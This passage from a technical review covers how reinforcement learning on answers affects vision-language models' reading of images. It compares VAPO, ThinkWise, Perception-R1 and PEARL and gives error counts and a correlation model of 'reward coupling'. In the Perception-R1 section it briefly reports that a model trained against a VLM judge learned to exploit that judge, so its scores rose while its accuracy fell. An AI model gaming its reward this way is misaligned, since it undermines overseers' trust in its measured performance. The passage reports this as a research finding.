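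Qwen2.5-VL-7B averaged 46.3% across ten benchmarks before training, 51.5% after GRPO and 55.9% after VAPO. VAPO added about half an hour to a 19-hour run. In a smaller experiment, adding the claims to the GRPO data as ordinary questions raised accuracy only from 49.0% to 49.3%, while using them as anchors raised it to 51.0%.

The anchor scores changed far more. Before training, the share of claims that Qwen2.5-VL-7B judged correctly fell to around 0.5 as the reasoning went on, which is what guessing would give. After training with VAPO, the share stayed around 0.9 throughout.

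A high anchor score shows that the model can still extract a fact from the image late in its reasoning when asked about it, but not that the model's own visual premises are true. For example, the response that misreads March as 45 still correctly answers that April was higher. If the claims at its anchors are about the colour of the bars or the position of the title, the model can judge them all correctly and receive the full reward, which reinforces the misreading.

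Tian and colleagues tried the obvious fix, which is to write claims about the facts needed to answer the question. This worked less well than the usual claims, averaging 50.6% against 52.5%, though GRPO averaged 49.0%. They suggest that the model could judge such claims from what it had already written, without looking. Restricting the claims to responses with correct answers probably makes this problem worse, because the text of those responses is usually reliable enough to copy from.

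The evidence that VAPO improves the model's own reading is therefore indirect, since it rests on higher accuracy. VAPO also helped less on the general benchmarks, where visual forgetting should hurt most. Compared with GRPO on the same data, it added about 3.5 points on the four general benchmarks, which include MMStar and HallusionBench, and about 5 on the six mathematics and logic benchmarks.

### Is fading attention the cause?

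Lyu and colleagues found that models adopt a planted false sentence while still attending to the image, and often to the object in question. This does not contradict the accuracy curves, because the two experiments concern different errors. Lyu and colleagues measured attention right after the opening sentence of the reasoning, when attention to the image had had little time to fade. The late accuracy losses in *More Thought, Less Accuracy?* arise in text the models wrote themselves. A model could adopt a false sentence at the start of a response while attending to the object, and its attention to the image could still fade towards the end.

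The results conflict with the broader claim by Tian and colleagues that visual forgetting is "the fundamental cause" holding visual reasoning back. One of their own experiments is also evidence against it. When they replaced the perception reward with a reward for attention to the image, average accuracy on six benchmarks was 51.8%, compared with 51.6% for GRPO and 56.0% for VAPO.

Two groups have tested more directly whether weak attention to the image is the cause, by doubling the weight of that attention while the model writes. In Lyu and colleagues' test, this changed recovery from a planted false sentence by a few points at most. In Shi and colleagues' test, where the image had been swapped, doubling the weight raised Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking's score from 36.6% to 54.8%, still 21 points below normal. The tests used different models and different amounts of misleading text, a single sentence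 in the first and a finished chain of reasoning in the second. Weak attention thus seems to be part of the problem once a model has written a lot, but it doesn't seem to explain well why a model accepts one false sentence at the start.

Shi and colleagues also varied how much of the old reasoning they kept, and accuracy fell steadily as they kept more. The drop may not be due to length alone, because a longer excerpt also contains more of the old premises, and the swapped-image experiment by Fan and colleagues showed that models reuse those premises.

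Total attention is a crude measure in any case, because a model can concentrate the same total on the relevant region or spread it over the whole picture (*Deeper Thought, Weaker Aim*, 2026). Even attention to the relevant region may not be enough. *PVFH-Bench* (2026) tests models with questions that falsely assume an object is in an image, when the image only contains something that resembles it. In 50 matched pairs of cases, the false premise barely reduced attention to the visible look-alike during the reasoning (to 93.1% of the comparison level), and attention to it was 17.4% higher while the model wrote its answer.

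Several newer training methods are still designed to counter visual forgetting. *Visually-Guided Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning* (2026) reports that forgetting increases as the response gets longer, and its method strengthens the image's influence at later steps. *Remember-R1* (2026) rewards persistent attention to the image, but it also rewards mentioning annotated visual details and attending to relevant regions.

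### When longer reasoning helps

The effect of reasoning depends heavily on the task. In *Look Light, Think Heavy*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared direct answers with step-by-step reasoning on twelve kinds of task. Reasoning raised average scores by 6.1 points in mathematics, 2.9 in science and 4.9 on questions about several images. It lowered them by 4.6 points for locating objects, 4.8 for counting objects and 3.3 for questions that combine an image with outside knowledge. On logic and algorithm puzzles, larger models tended to improve with reasoning, while smaller ones often did worse.

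They also used GPT-4.1 to mark expressions of doubt in the models' responses. Doubts about the reasoning became more frequent until the middle of a response, then less frequent. Doubts about the image ("Let me double-check the image") fell steadily from the start. When the researchers hid crucial parts of the image behind a mosaic, the responses contained more doubts of both kinds, but the models still rarely declined to answer.

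Newer models give less reason to think that length itself does harm. *S1Arena-MM* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cut reasoning off at limits between 128 and 2,048 tokens and found almost the reverse of the 2025 curve. Very short reasoning could lower scores, by more than 13 points for DiffusionGemma, while higher limits helped. Qwen3.8-27B improved on image questions with an average of about 400 tokens of reasoning, which is more than Vision-R1's typical full response. But for 10 of 13 models, reasoning made the probabilities they assigned to the possible answers less accurate, which suggests that they also became surer of their mistakes.

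Longer reasoning also helped in two other studies. In *PerceptionComp* (2026), a test of demanding video questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash did better with every increase in its reasoning budget from 1,024 to 8,192 tokens. *Reading, Not Thinking* (2026) examined why models do worse when text problems are presented as images. The models reasoned more briefly about the images, and training them to write long chains again recovered accuracy.

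In *ThinkWise*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to teach models when to reason at length. Their method measures how strongly the early part of a response attends to the image, compared with other responses to the same question, and adjusts the reward for length accordingly.

| Early attention to the image | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Shorter responses earn more | Longer responses earn more, especially on hard questions |
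| Weak | Extra length costs reward | Length makes no difference |

A separate reward favours correct responses with strong attention. Across eight benchmarks, a 3-billion-parameter model averaged 50.2% accuracy, compared with 45.7% with GRPO, and a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 58.8%, compared with 55.5%. The responses were 16.8% shorter than those of PAPO, the strongest competing method.

The length rule contributed little of this gain. Removing it lowered accuracy by less than a point at either size and generally made responses longer, while removing the attention reward eliminated nearly all of the gain over GRPO. By contrast, the attention reward that Tian and colleagues tried failed. They rewarded total attention across all layers, but Zhou and colleagues ranked responses to the same question by their early attention in the middle layers. Neither study shows whether this explains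 the different results.

Zhou and colleagues caution that their signal does not measure whether the model has seen correctly. If the model attends strongly to the March bar, reads it as 45 and answers 11%, the response counts as strong attention with a wrong answer. ThinkWise would then encourage the model to reason for longer, which helps only if the model looks at the bar again.

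## Counting misreadings before and after training on correct answers

VAPO and ThinkWise supplement the answer-level reward because their designers expect that reward alone to do little for perception. A direct test is to give a model the same problems before and after training on correct answers and count its misreadings each time. Xiao and colleagues did this before designing Perception-R1, and Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Perceptual-Evidence Anchored Reinforced Learning for Multimodal Reasoning*, did it before designing PEARL. In both studies, the models' reasoning clearly improved, but their reading improved little, if at all.

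### Fifty geometry problems

Xiao and colleagues trained Qwen2-VL-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B on Geometry3K, a set of geometry problems with diagrams. The reward depended only on the answer and its format. One problem shows a circle with centre G and radius 26, and a chord 10 from the centre. The answer is half the chord's length, $\sqrt{26^2 - 10^2} = 24$. Before training, Qwen2.5-VL-7B relied on the non-existent right triangle mentioned earlier to solve this problem. After training, it used a segment RG, which does not exist either, and again answered correctly.

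Three annotators read the models' reasoning and looked for false descriptions of anything in the image essential to the solution. They began with wrong answers from the trained models. Among 50 wrong answers on the MathVista benchmark, they attributed 72% to misreadings for Qwen2-VL and 78% for Qwen2.5-VL. Among 25 wrong answers on MathVerse, the figures were 68% and 76%.

Those percentages describe the errors that remained after training. To find out what training had changed, the team compared each model with its untrained version on 50 MathVista problems:

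| Response | Qwen2-VL, before | Qwen2-VL, after | Qwen2.5-VL, before | Qwen2.5-VL, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct reading, right answer | 15 | 23 | 19 | 23 |
| Correct reading, wrong answer | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Misreading, right answer | 4 | 5 | 11 | 15 |
| Misreading, wrong answer | 27 | 22 | 17 | 11 |

After training, Qwen2-VL gave 9 more right answers but read only 4 more diagrams correctly, and Qwen2.5-VL gave 8 more right answers but read only 2 more diagrams correctly. Wrong answers after a correct reading almost disappeared.

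To check whether reading had improved at all, the researchers used McNemar's test, which compares two sets of results on the same problems. It ignores every problem on which the model read correctly both times or misread both times. For Qwen2-VL, that leaves six problems: one that the model read correctly only before training and five that it read correctly only after. If training had no effect on reading, each of these six would be equally likely to fall on either side, like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as one against five, in either direction, is

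$$p = 2 \cdot \frac{\binom{6}{0} + \binom{6}{1}}{2^6} = 2 \cdot \frac{1 + 6}{64} \approx 0.22.$$

For Qwen2.5-VL, the split was two against four, which gives $p = 0.69$. This is above 0.05, the usual threshold for significance, so Xiao and colleagues concluded that training on answers "fails to improve" perception.

The test cannot support so strong a conclusion. With only six informative problems, the p-value falls below 0.05 only if all six change in the same direction, which gives 0.03. Even if training really made improvements five times as common as losses, the test would miss the effect about two times in three. With the same proportions in 150 problems, the split would be 3 against 15 and the p-value 0.008. The data are therefore compatible with either no improvement in reading or a real improvement of several percentage points. They do suggest that answers improved faster than reading,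 since the counts for both models show this pattern.

### Right answers that rest on a misreading

Before training, 11 of Qwen2.5-VL's 30 right answers on these problems (37%) followed a misreading. The proportion was nearly the same after training, at 15 of 38 (39%). Half of the eight additional right answers therefore came with a false description of the diagram. Qwen2-VL's right answers followed a misreading less often, in 4 of 19 cases before training and 5 of 28 after.

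In another MathVista problem, Qwen2.5-VL misread the lengths both before and after training on answers, but chose the correct answer each time. The question asks for the radius $x$ of a circle and offers four choices. A tangent from a point L is 17 long, and the line from L to the centre runs for 10 before it enters the circle. By the Pythagorean theorem, $x^2 + 17^2 = (x + 10)^2$, so $x = 9.45$. The untrained model took 10 as the length of the whole line to the centre, which led to $x^2 = -189$. It then cited a "reference solution" that the problem does not contain and chose 9.45. After training, the model swapped the two lengths, calculated 13.75, and chose 9.45 because it "seems close".

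Correct responses that contain a misreading also occur in larger commercial models and outside geometry. *Do You See Me* (Kanade and Ganu, 2025) tested models on 150 picture puzzles of the kind found in IQ tests, where the solver completes a pattern of simple shapes. Claude Sonnet 3.5 did best, with 41% correct (about 62 puzzles). The researchers labelled its responses by hand and found a misreading in 29.0% of the correct ones (about 18). Only 54.8% of the correct responses had no errors of any kind. The sample is too small to fix the rate closely, and one model's results on abstract puzzles are weak evidence of how often this happens with charts or photographs.

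### Counts on larger benchmarks

Zhang and colleagues trained a Qwen2.5-VL model with GRPO and compared its failures with the untrained model's on We-Math, a mathematics benchmark with many diagrams. They sorted the failures into perception errors (misinterpreting visual facts, such as an object's attributes or an element of a diagram) and reasoning errors (faulty logic or wrong calculations). GRPO substantially reduced the reasoning errors, but the number of perception errors stayed "almost unchanged".

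Counting misreadings only in wrong answers can overstate how much training on correct answers improves perception. On the 50 geometry problems, misreadings among Qwen2.5-VL's wrong answers fell from 17 to 11, but misreadings across all its responses fell only from 28 to 26, because the model had learned to reach the right answer despite a misreading more often. This bias makes the We-Math result more telling, since even a count of failures alone showed almost no improvement there.

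A third comparison, in *Perception-Consistency Multimodal Large Language Models Reasoning via Caption-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), does not reproduce the contrast on We-Math, because perception errors and other errors both fell only slightly. GPT-5 assigned each wrong answer on MathVista's 1,000 test questions to one of seven categories. Before GRPO, Qwen2.5-VL-7B made 308 errors, 51.3% of them perception errors. After GRPO it made 299, with nearly the same share. Perception errors fell from about 158 to about 153, and other errors from about 150 to about 146.

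The group's own method did lower the share of perception errors. It pairs each training image with a caption written by a larger VLM and trains the model to respond to the image much as it would to the caption. Errors fell to 264, of which 45.8% were perception errors. By the same arithmetic, that is about 32 fewer perception errors than with GRPO, and about 3 fewer errors of all other kinds combined.

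### Why the shares differ

Several groups have published the share of a model's errors that come from perception. In *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025) examined by hand 200 errors made by Qwen2.5-VL-3B after GRPO and attributed 67.0% to perception. They report that their method, PAPO, which trains the model to depend more on the image, reduced perception errors by 30.5%. The table lists this figure with the others, including the one for Vision-R1 from the previous section.

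| Study | Model | Wrong answers examined | Labelled by | Due to perception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues | Qwen2-VL-7B after training on answers | 50 from MathVista, 25 from MathVerse | Three people | 72%, 68% |
| Xiao and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL-7B after training on answers | 50 from MathVista, 25 from MathVerse | Three people | 78%, 76% |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL-3B after GRPO | 200 from four benchmarks | People | 67.0% |
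| Tian and colleagues | Vision-R1, 7B | From four benchmarks | GPT-5 | 55.23% |
| Tu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, untrained | All 308 from MathVista | GPT-5 | 51.3% |

An average of these numbers would mean very little, because the results differ widely even for similar models on the same benchmark. The figure was 78% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B after training on answers in the first study, and about 51% after GRPO in the last. The first study used only geometry problems from MathVista, where a solution usually depends on reading several labels correctly, while the last used the whole test set, which also contains word problems and textbook questions.

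The studies also categorize errors differently. The three annotators checked whether a response contained a misreading that mattered. Wang and colleagues divided errors into perception, reasoning, calculation and inconsistency, while Tu and colleagues had GPT-5 choose one of seven categories. A response that misreads a label and then misapplies a theorem can therefore count as a perception error in one study and a reasoning error in another. GPT-5 may also misread the image when checking a response against it.

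The share of wrong answers that contain a misreading is also a poor measure of progress, because it depends on how many other errors there are. In the sample of 50 problems, misreadings appeared in 27 of Qwen2-VL's 31 wrong answers before training and in all 22 afterwards. The share rose from 87% to 100%, even though the number of wrong answers with misreadings fell from 27 to 22.

Across the studies, perception caused at least half of the errors in each group of models and tests. All these figures describe models from 2024 and 2025, and newer models may make a different mix.

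### Perception-R1: a reward for stating the right facts

Xiao and colleagues kept the answer-level reward and added the perception reward introduced earlier, in which a judge model checks each response against a list of visual facts. To make the lists, they had Gemini 2.5 Pro solve the 2,101 training problems in Geometry3K and kept the 1,442 solutions that reached the right answer. A text-only model, Qwen2.5-32B, then extracted the visual facts from each solution.

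This procedure assumes that a solution with the right answer also reads the diagram correctly. That would be a mistake with the smaller models just examined, but Gemini was more reliable. In a manual check of 100 samples, only four contained minor misreadings.

The choice of problems mattered too. In a sample from Geometry3K, 82% of the extracted facts were available only in the image. In GeoQA+, another set of geometry problems, 25% were, and the rest came from the question's text or needed some reasoning. A reward based on the GeoQA+ facts would mostly have reinforced copying the question or drawing inferences.

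In the bar chart example, when the question is which month was higher, the new reward favors responses that read March correctly over those that misread it, although all of them answer April. If every response misreads March in the same way, the model still learns nothing about the bar.

The reward also had a side effect, which was that responses became repetitive. The researchers therefore added a penalty for repeated phrases. Averaged over eight benchmarks, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored as follows:

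| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 47.4% |
| GRPO | 50.6% |
| GRPO with the repetition penalty | 51.7% |
| GRPO with the perception reward | 51.6% |
| Perception-R1 (both additions) | 53.0% |
| Perception-R1 with a VLM as judge, without fact lists | 51.0% |
| Fine-tuning on Gemini's solutions | 44.1% |

Perception-R1 scored 2.4 points higher than GRPO. The repetition penalty alone accounted for 1.1 of those points, and the perception reward added about 1.3. On the version of MathVerse that puts the whole problem into the image, Perception-R1 scored 50.1% and GRPO scored 47.1%.

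The judge was the weak point. When a 32-billion-parameter VLM scored each response directly against the image, the scores it gave rose quickly and levelled off after about 100 training steps. From then on, the model's answers were less accurate than under Perception-R1, apparently because the model had learned to exploit the judge. Small text-only judges also caused problems, even with the fact lists. With a 7-billion-parameter judge, training lowered the model's accuracy from 47.4% to 46.1% on MathVerse and from 25.1% to 24.2% on MathVision.

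Random mistakes did less harm, because a model in training can exploit a judge's errors only if they are predictable. When the team reversed 20% of the larger judge's verdicts at random, the average fell only to 51.5%, still above plain GRPO but no better than GRPO with the repetition penalty.

The group also repeated its count on the same 50 problems after training. Qwen2.5-VL-7B read 30 diagrams correctly, up from 22. Ten problems went from a misreading to a correct reading, and two went the other way ($p = 0.04$). This is direct evidence that the model's reading improved, and few other studies offer any.

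But the test compares Perception-R1 with the untrained model. The model trained on answers alone read 24 diagrams correctly, six fewer than Perception-R1. That difference would be significant only if Perception-R1 also read all 24 of those diagrams correctly. If it misread one of them and read seven others correctly, the p-value would be 0.07. The 50 problems therefore leave some doubt about whether the perception reward improved reading more than the answer-level reward did, although the benchmark scores suggest that it did.

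### PEARL: a checklist and a gate

Zhang and colleagues use checklists that a program can mark by fixed rules, without a judge. Before training, GPT-4.1 writes a checklist for each problem, made up of simple questions about the image with short answers such as a number or a label. Some questions ask for a plainly visible fact, and others for a count, a pattern or the result of one easy calculation.

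During training, the model first answers the whole checklist five times without writing any reasoning. If the average score, $\bar{R}_p$, is zero, the model skips the problem in that step, so it cannot learn to reason from something it has not seen. Otherwise, it writes five full responses, and the advantage of each is multiplied by $\min(\bar{R}_p, 0.5)$, so a low checklist score reduces how much the model learns from the problem. The checklist answers also earn their own reward, which trains perception directly through a second GRPO objective with a tenth of the weight.

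The gate is lenient because it closes only if all five attempts get every question wrong. Suppose the checklist for the bar chart asks for the values of March and April, which are 40 and 50, and the model answers 45 and 50 every time. Its average is 0.5, which is enough for the full weight. If the problem asks which month was higher, GRPO then reinforces the responses that answer April, including their misreading of March. The checklist does not correct the error, since all five attempts get the same score and so have an advantage of zero. If one of them had read March as 40, the second objective would have favoured it.

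PEARL also tests the model's reading separately from its reasoning, using a checklist. It applies one multiplier to all responses to a problem, whereas Perception-R1 rewards the facts that each response states. Under PEARL, a response that misreads March gets the same credit for answering April as one that reads it correctly, even if the model has just done well on the checklist. PEARL therefore relies on better reading in the checklist carrying over to the reasoning.

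It seems to carry over to some extent. On We-Math, PEARL substantially reduced both perception and reasoning errors, where GRPO had reduced only the latter. Average accuracy on six mathematics and logic benchmarks also rose:

| Model | Untrained | GRPO | PEARL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 31.8% | 34.8% | 39.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 40.1% | 44.2% | 47.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 52.6% | 54.6% | 56.0% |
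| Qwen3-VL-8B | 62.0% | 61.1% | 63.5% |

The abstract reports a gain of 6.6 points over GRPO on MathVerse, but the detailed results for the 7-billion-parameter model show a gain of 4.4 points (50.8% against 46.4%).

Some of the improvement comes from something other than perception. For the same model, adding the checklist to GRPO raised the average from 44.2% to 45.8%. Changing the rule for discarding uninformative problems and removing a term that keeps the model close to its starting point raised it to 46.7%. Adding the gate and the multiplier raised it to 47.9%. When the researchers set the weight of the checklist objective to zero, the average was only 44.8%, so the gate and the multiplier evidently do little unless the model also trains on the checklist.

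Training on the checklist alone worked almost as well as GRPO for the 7-billion-parameter model. After training on checklist questions made from Geometry3K, but no full problems, the model averaged 42.4%, compared with 43.0% after GRPO on the full problems and 45.4% with PEARL. The smaller model benefited much less, reaching 32.8% with the checklist alone and 35.3% with GRPO.

The content of the questions mattered more than their number. Replacing PEARL's checklist with a longer one, based on a detailed description of the whole image, lowered the average from 47.9% to 45.5%. With VAPO, by contrast, general claims worked better than claims about the facts needed for the answer, perhaps because the model could copy those facts from its reasoning. PEARL's questions come with only the image, without any reasoning to copy from.

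Qwen3-VL-8B is the newest model in these experiments and the only one that GRPO made worse. The cause may be the 2,048-token limit that Zhang and colleagues set on responses during training, since this model tends to write longer ones. PEARL used the same limit and still raised the average score by 1.5 points over the untrained model, but the score on DynaMath, which tests how well models handle variations of a problem, fell from 50.1% to 47.8%.

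## Graph colouring and Sudoku: why the answer reward teaches reasoning more than reading

The error counts in the last section suggest that training on answers improves reasoning faster than reading, but they do not explain why. They also depend on people or GPT-5 to decide what counts as a misreading. To look for the cause, Wu and colleagues used graph colouring and Sudoku puzzles, in which a program can score both reading and reasoning. They trained two small models, Qwen3-VL-2B and InternVL3.5-2B, by supervised fine-tuning and by reinforcement learning. Reasoning improved more than reading under both methods, but for different reasons.

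### Scoring reading and reasoning separately

Each graph-colouring image shows seven to nine points, with lines joining some of them. The model must colour the points so that no two joined points match, using as few colours as possible. In the Sudoku images, the given digits are handwritten, and the model must complete the nine-by-nine grid.

A program draws each image from text, so every image has an exact transcription: the list of lines, or the partly filled grid. Photographs and most charts have no single correct description of this kind. The models write their own transcription before they start to reason, which allows three scores:

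- *End-to-end accuracy* is the share of puzzles the model solves from the image.
- *Perception accuracy* is the share of images it transcribes correctly.
- *Counterfactual reasoning accuracy* is the share of puzzles it solves when it starts from the true transcription instead of its own.

The last score distinguishes a model that cannot solve the puzzle from one that has solved a different puzzle. For the bar chart, the equivalent test would be to tell the model that the bars stand at 40 and 50 and check whether it answers 25%.

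After reinforcement learning on answers, Qwen3-VL-2B transcribed 22.6% of the graphs correctly and solved 31.0% when given the correct transcription. If the two skills were independent and every misreading ruined the answer, the model would have solved about 7% from the image, but it solved 18.8%. Some of the difference probably arises because graphs that are easier to transcribe are also easier to colour. Misreadings can also be harmless in this task. If the model adds a line that isn't in the image, it will give the two points joined by that line different colours, and its solution can still be valid for the real graph. If it misses a line, the two points may end up with different colours anyway.

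### Fine-tuning on worked solutions

In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to predict worked solutions token by token, and the standard loss averages the prediction error over all tokens. In these solutions, the transcription made up about 2.5% of the tokens and contributed about 1.3% of the loss. Reasoning, including checks and corrections, made up the rest, so it received most of the training.

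Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, had guessed at this cause a year earlier, when fine-tuning made an 11-billion-parameter model worse at recognizing playing cards. Wu and colleagues tested it by averaging the loss separately over the transcription ($L_p$) and the reasoning ($L_r$):

$$L = \lambda L_p + (1-\lambda) L_r.$$

The ordinary loss corresponds to a $\lambda$ of about 0.025. A larger fixed $\lambda$ raised end-to-end accuracy by up to 13.8 percentage points, and NGDiff, a method that adjusts $\lambda$ during training to balance the two parts, raised it by up to 18.2. A modest increase in the weight on transcription gave the best results, while too much weight hurt reasoning. The same trade-off appeared when the models were first trained on transcription alone, so it isn't limited to models that start out reading badly.

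### Why the same remedy fails in reinforcement learning

The researchers then gave transcription tokens more weight in GRPO. Reading got worse, and so did end-to-end accuracy.

Extra weight on the transcription strengthens a correct signal in fine-tuning, where every token has a correct target. With an answer-level reward, GRPO penalizes even a correct transcription whenever the solution fails, so the extra weight also amplifies these mistaken penalties.

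Wu and colleagues sampled 2,500 responses for each model and task, then calculated the correlation between the answer reward and each skill, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation ranged from 0.34 to 0.43 for a correct transcription and from 0.65 to 1.00 for correct reasoning. They call this difference *reward coupling*, meaning that the reward tracks reasoning more closely than reading.

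For this comparison, reasoning counted as correct if it was right given the model's own transcription. The correlation of 1.00 in one setting therefore means that almost no response there reasoned correctly from a misread puzzle to a wrong answer. This may be because some misreadings make a puzzle unsolvable, as when a wrong digit makes a Sudoku contradict itself. The reasoning score would then depend partly on reading, which would make the difference between the two correlations look larger than it is.

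### How lucky answers weaken the signal

A small probability model shows what loosens the link between reading and reward. Let $p$ be the chance that a response reads the image correctly, $r$ the chance of a right answer after a correct reading, and $g$ the chance of a right answer after a misreading. The overall chance of a right answer is

$$m = pr + (1-p)g.$$

A response both reads and answers correctly with probability $pr$. If reading and reward were unrelated, this probability would be $pm$. The difference between the two is the covariance:

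$$pr - pm = p(1-p)(r-g).$$

Dividing by the standard deviations of reading, $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, and of the reward, $\sqrt{m(1-m)}$, gives the correlation:

$$\rho = \frac{(r-g)\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{\sqrt{m(1-m)}}.$$

Suppose a model reads half of the images correctly ($p = 0.5$) and answers 40% of those correctly ($r = 0.4$). If a misreading always leads to a wrong answer ($g = 0$), the correlation between reading correctly and answering correctly is 0.50. If a quarter of the misreadings still lead to a right answer ($g = 0.25$), the correlation falls to 0.16, even though the model reads just as well. Random guessing on a multiple-choice question with four options gives $g = 0.25$.

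The correlation also determines how strongly GRPO favours a correct reading. *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) shows that, with rewards of 0 and 1, a right answer has an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-m)/m}$ and a wrong one $-\sqrt{m/(1-m)}$, where $m$ is the share of right answers in the group. In a large group, responses with a correct reading therefore have an average advantage of $\rho\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$, and those with a misreading $-\rho\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$. When $p$ is 0.5, these are $\rho$ and $-\rho$.

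Real groups are small, so chance can make the reward favour misreadings. For example, a group of eight might have four responses that read the image correctly and four that misread it. When $g = 0$, the correct readings get a higher average reward in 87% of such groups. In the rest, all eight answers are wrong and the reward has no effect on training. When $g = 0.25$, the correct readings get a higher average reward in only 54% of groups. The misreadings do in 20%, and training then pushes the model towards them.

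The 50 geometry problems that Xiao and colleagues checked by hand give a rough idea of these values outside puzzles. Before training, Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 19 of 22 problems correctly after a correct reading and 11 of 28 after a misreading, so $r$ was 0.86, $g$ was 0.39 and the correlation was 0.48. For Qwen2-VL-7B, $g$ was only 0.13 and the correlation was 0.66. These samples are small, but they show that the correlation can differ considerably between models on the same problems.

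Weak reasoning also lowers the correlation between correct reading and reward, because correct readings then often go unrewarded. With $p = 0.5$ and $g = 0$, raising $r$ from 0.4 to 0.8 raises the correlation from 0.50 to 0.82. An answer reward could therefore teach reading effectively if the model reasons reliably and misreadings nearly always lead to wrong answers.

The card game that Chu and colleagues studied comes close to the last condition. The model sees four playing cards and must combine their numbers into a formula that equals 24. Reinforcement learning improved card recognition. When the model was trained only on black cards, reinforcement learning raised its success on red cards from 23.6% to 41.2%, while fine-tuning lowered it to 13.7%. But the reward depended directly on reading as well as on the outcome, so these results don't show that rewarding the outcome alone is enough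 to teach reading. The model lost an extra 1.5 points for failing to recognize the cards. It also lost 2 points for a formula containing numbers that were not on the cards, compared with 1 for a formula that used the right cards but missed the target.

### When every response makes the same misreading

GRPO compares responses only with others to the same question, so a correlation between correct readings and correct answers across many questions can overstate how much the answer reward teaches reading. Suppose a model always reads half of the puzzles correctly and always misreads the other half. With $r = 0.4$ and $g = 0$, the correlation across all responses is 0.50. But all the responses in a group contain the same reading, so GRPO can't favour a correct reading over a wrong one. If the 2,500 responses in each of Wu and colleagues' settings cover many puzzles, as seems likely, some of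 the correlation they measured may come from differences between puzzles, which GRPO can't use.

A shared misreading survives when every answer is wrong, as in the earlier example, and also when some answers are right. Suppose all eight responses misread March as 45 when asked which month was higher. Six answer April, and two mix up the labels and answer March. Each of the six has an advantage of 0.58, and each of the two has −1.73. The model learns from this group to keep the labels straight, but the advantages sum to zero, so training encourages the misreading as much as it discourages it.

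Sullivan and Koller (2025), in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, prove an exact version of this result, assuming that training weights all tokens equally and makes one update per batch. Under these assumptions, GRPO treats an opening passage shared by several responses as if it had earned their average reward. If all eight responses begin with the same false description, that average is the average of the whole group, so the description's advantage is exactly zero. When the wording differs, the cancellation may not be exact for each token, but the group still contains no correct reading for training to favour.

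As with Perception-R1, adding a perception reward does not help unless at least one response reads the bar correctly.

Models tend to repeat their misreadings. Xu and Wang (2026), in *Practice in Text, Act in Pixels*, had Qwen3-VL-4B list the elements on the screens of simulated phone apps. Even with random sampling, 61.1% of the elements it misread in one run were misread again in another, compared with 29.8% if errors had been independent. *From Seeing to Reporting* (2026), whose tests include GPT-6.1 and Sonnet 5.5, reports that errors about individual objects still recur across calls in the newest models it covers.

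Labelled examples can correct such errors because they supply the right reading even if the model never produces it. Xu and Wang fine-tuned their screen reader on about 2,000 screenshots paired with the true text, and the agent that relied on it then completed 80.9% of its tasks. When they instead used the same number of screenshots to train the agent on its own successful attempts, it completed 55.6%. The comparison is somewhat uneven because the agent was a separate language model, so training it could not change how the screen reader interpreted the screen. On apps that the labelled screenshots did not cover, the screen reader made fewer mistakes, but task success did not measurably improve.

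### Adding a reward for correct transcription

Since the answer reward tracks reading poorly, Wu and colleagues added a term that rewards it directly:

$$R = \alpha a_p + (1-\alpha) a,$$

where $a_p$ scores the transcription, $a$ scores the answer, and $\alpha$ sets the balance. The table gives end-to-end accuracy, using the best value of $\alpha$ for each setting.

| Model and task | Before reinforcement learning | Answer reward only | With perception reward |
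|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B, graph colouring | 10.2% | 18.8% | 22.4% |
| InternVL3.5-2B, graph colouring | 15.8% | 20.6% | 22.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B, Sudoku | 18.4% | 50.6% | 56.6% |
| InternVL3.5-2B, Sudoku | 14.6% | 40.2% | 38.6% |

The perception reward raised accuracy by 2.0 to 6.0 points in three settings and lowered it by 1.6 points in the fourth. These differences are uncertain because most of the scores come from a single training run and a test of 500 puzzles, and because choosing the best of several values of $\alpha$ favours the new reward. When the team repeated a Sudoku run with $\alpha = 0.8$ five times, accuracy averaged 54.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.0 points. The typical gain for Qwen3-VL-2B on Sudoku may therefore be closer to 4 points than to 6.

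Larger values of $\alpha$ generally improved reading and weakened reasoning. The probability model shows why. With $p = 0.5$, $r = 0.4$ and $g = 0.25$, setting $\alpha$ to 0.5 raises the correlation between the reward and reading from 0.16 to 0.78, but lowers the correlation between the reward and a right answer from 1 to 0.74, because a response with a correct transcription and a wrong answer now gets half the reward. On graph colouring, Qwen3-VL-2B's perception accuracy was 25.4% with this reward and 22.6% without it, while its counterfactual reasoning accuracy was 30.0% with it and 31.0% without it.

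### Substitutes for the true transcription

Outside synthetic puzzles, a true transcription is rarely available. Wu and colleagues compared three substitutes by how closely each one tracked correct transcription:

- CLIP, a model that measures how well a text matches an image, scores the transcription for similarity to the picture.
- In *self-reward*, a method from *Self-Rewarding Vision-Language Model via Reasoning Decomposition* (2025), the model tries to solve the problem again from its own transcription, without the image. The transcription earns a reward if this attempt succeeds.
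- In *teacher reward*, a stronger model, here Gemini 3 Flash, writes its own transcription, and a program compares the two.

The table gives the correlation of each reward with correct transcription, with Qwen's value before InternVL's.

| Reward | Graph colouring | Sudoku |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer | 0.35, 0.41 | 0.42, 0.43 |
| CLIP similarity | 0.00, 0.00 | 0.06, 0.08 |
| Self-reward, one attempt | 0.32, 0.37 | 0.47, 0.46 |
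| Self-reward, average of four attempts | 0.66, 0.67 | 0.71, 0.70 |
| Teacher reward | 0.96, 0.96 | 0.75, 0.72 |

CLIP similarity is nearly useless here, since a missing line or a wrong digit barely changes how well the text matches the picture overall.

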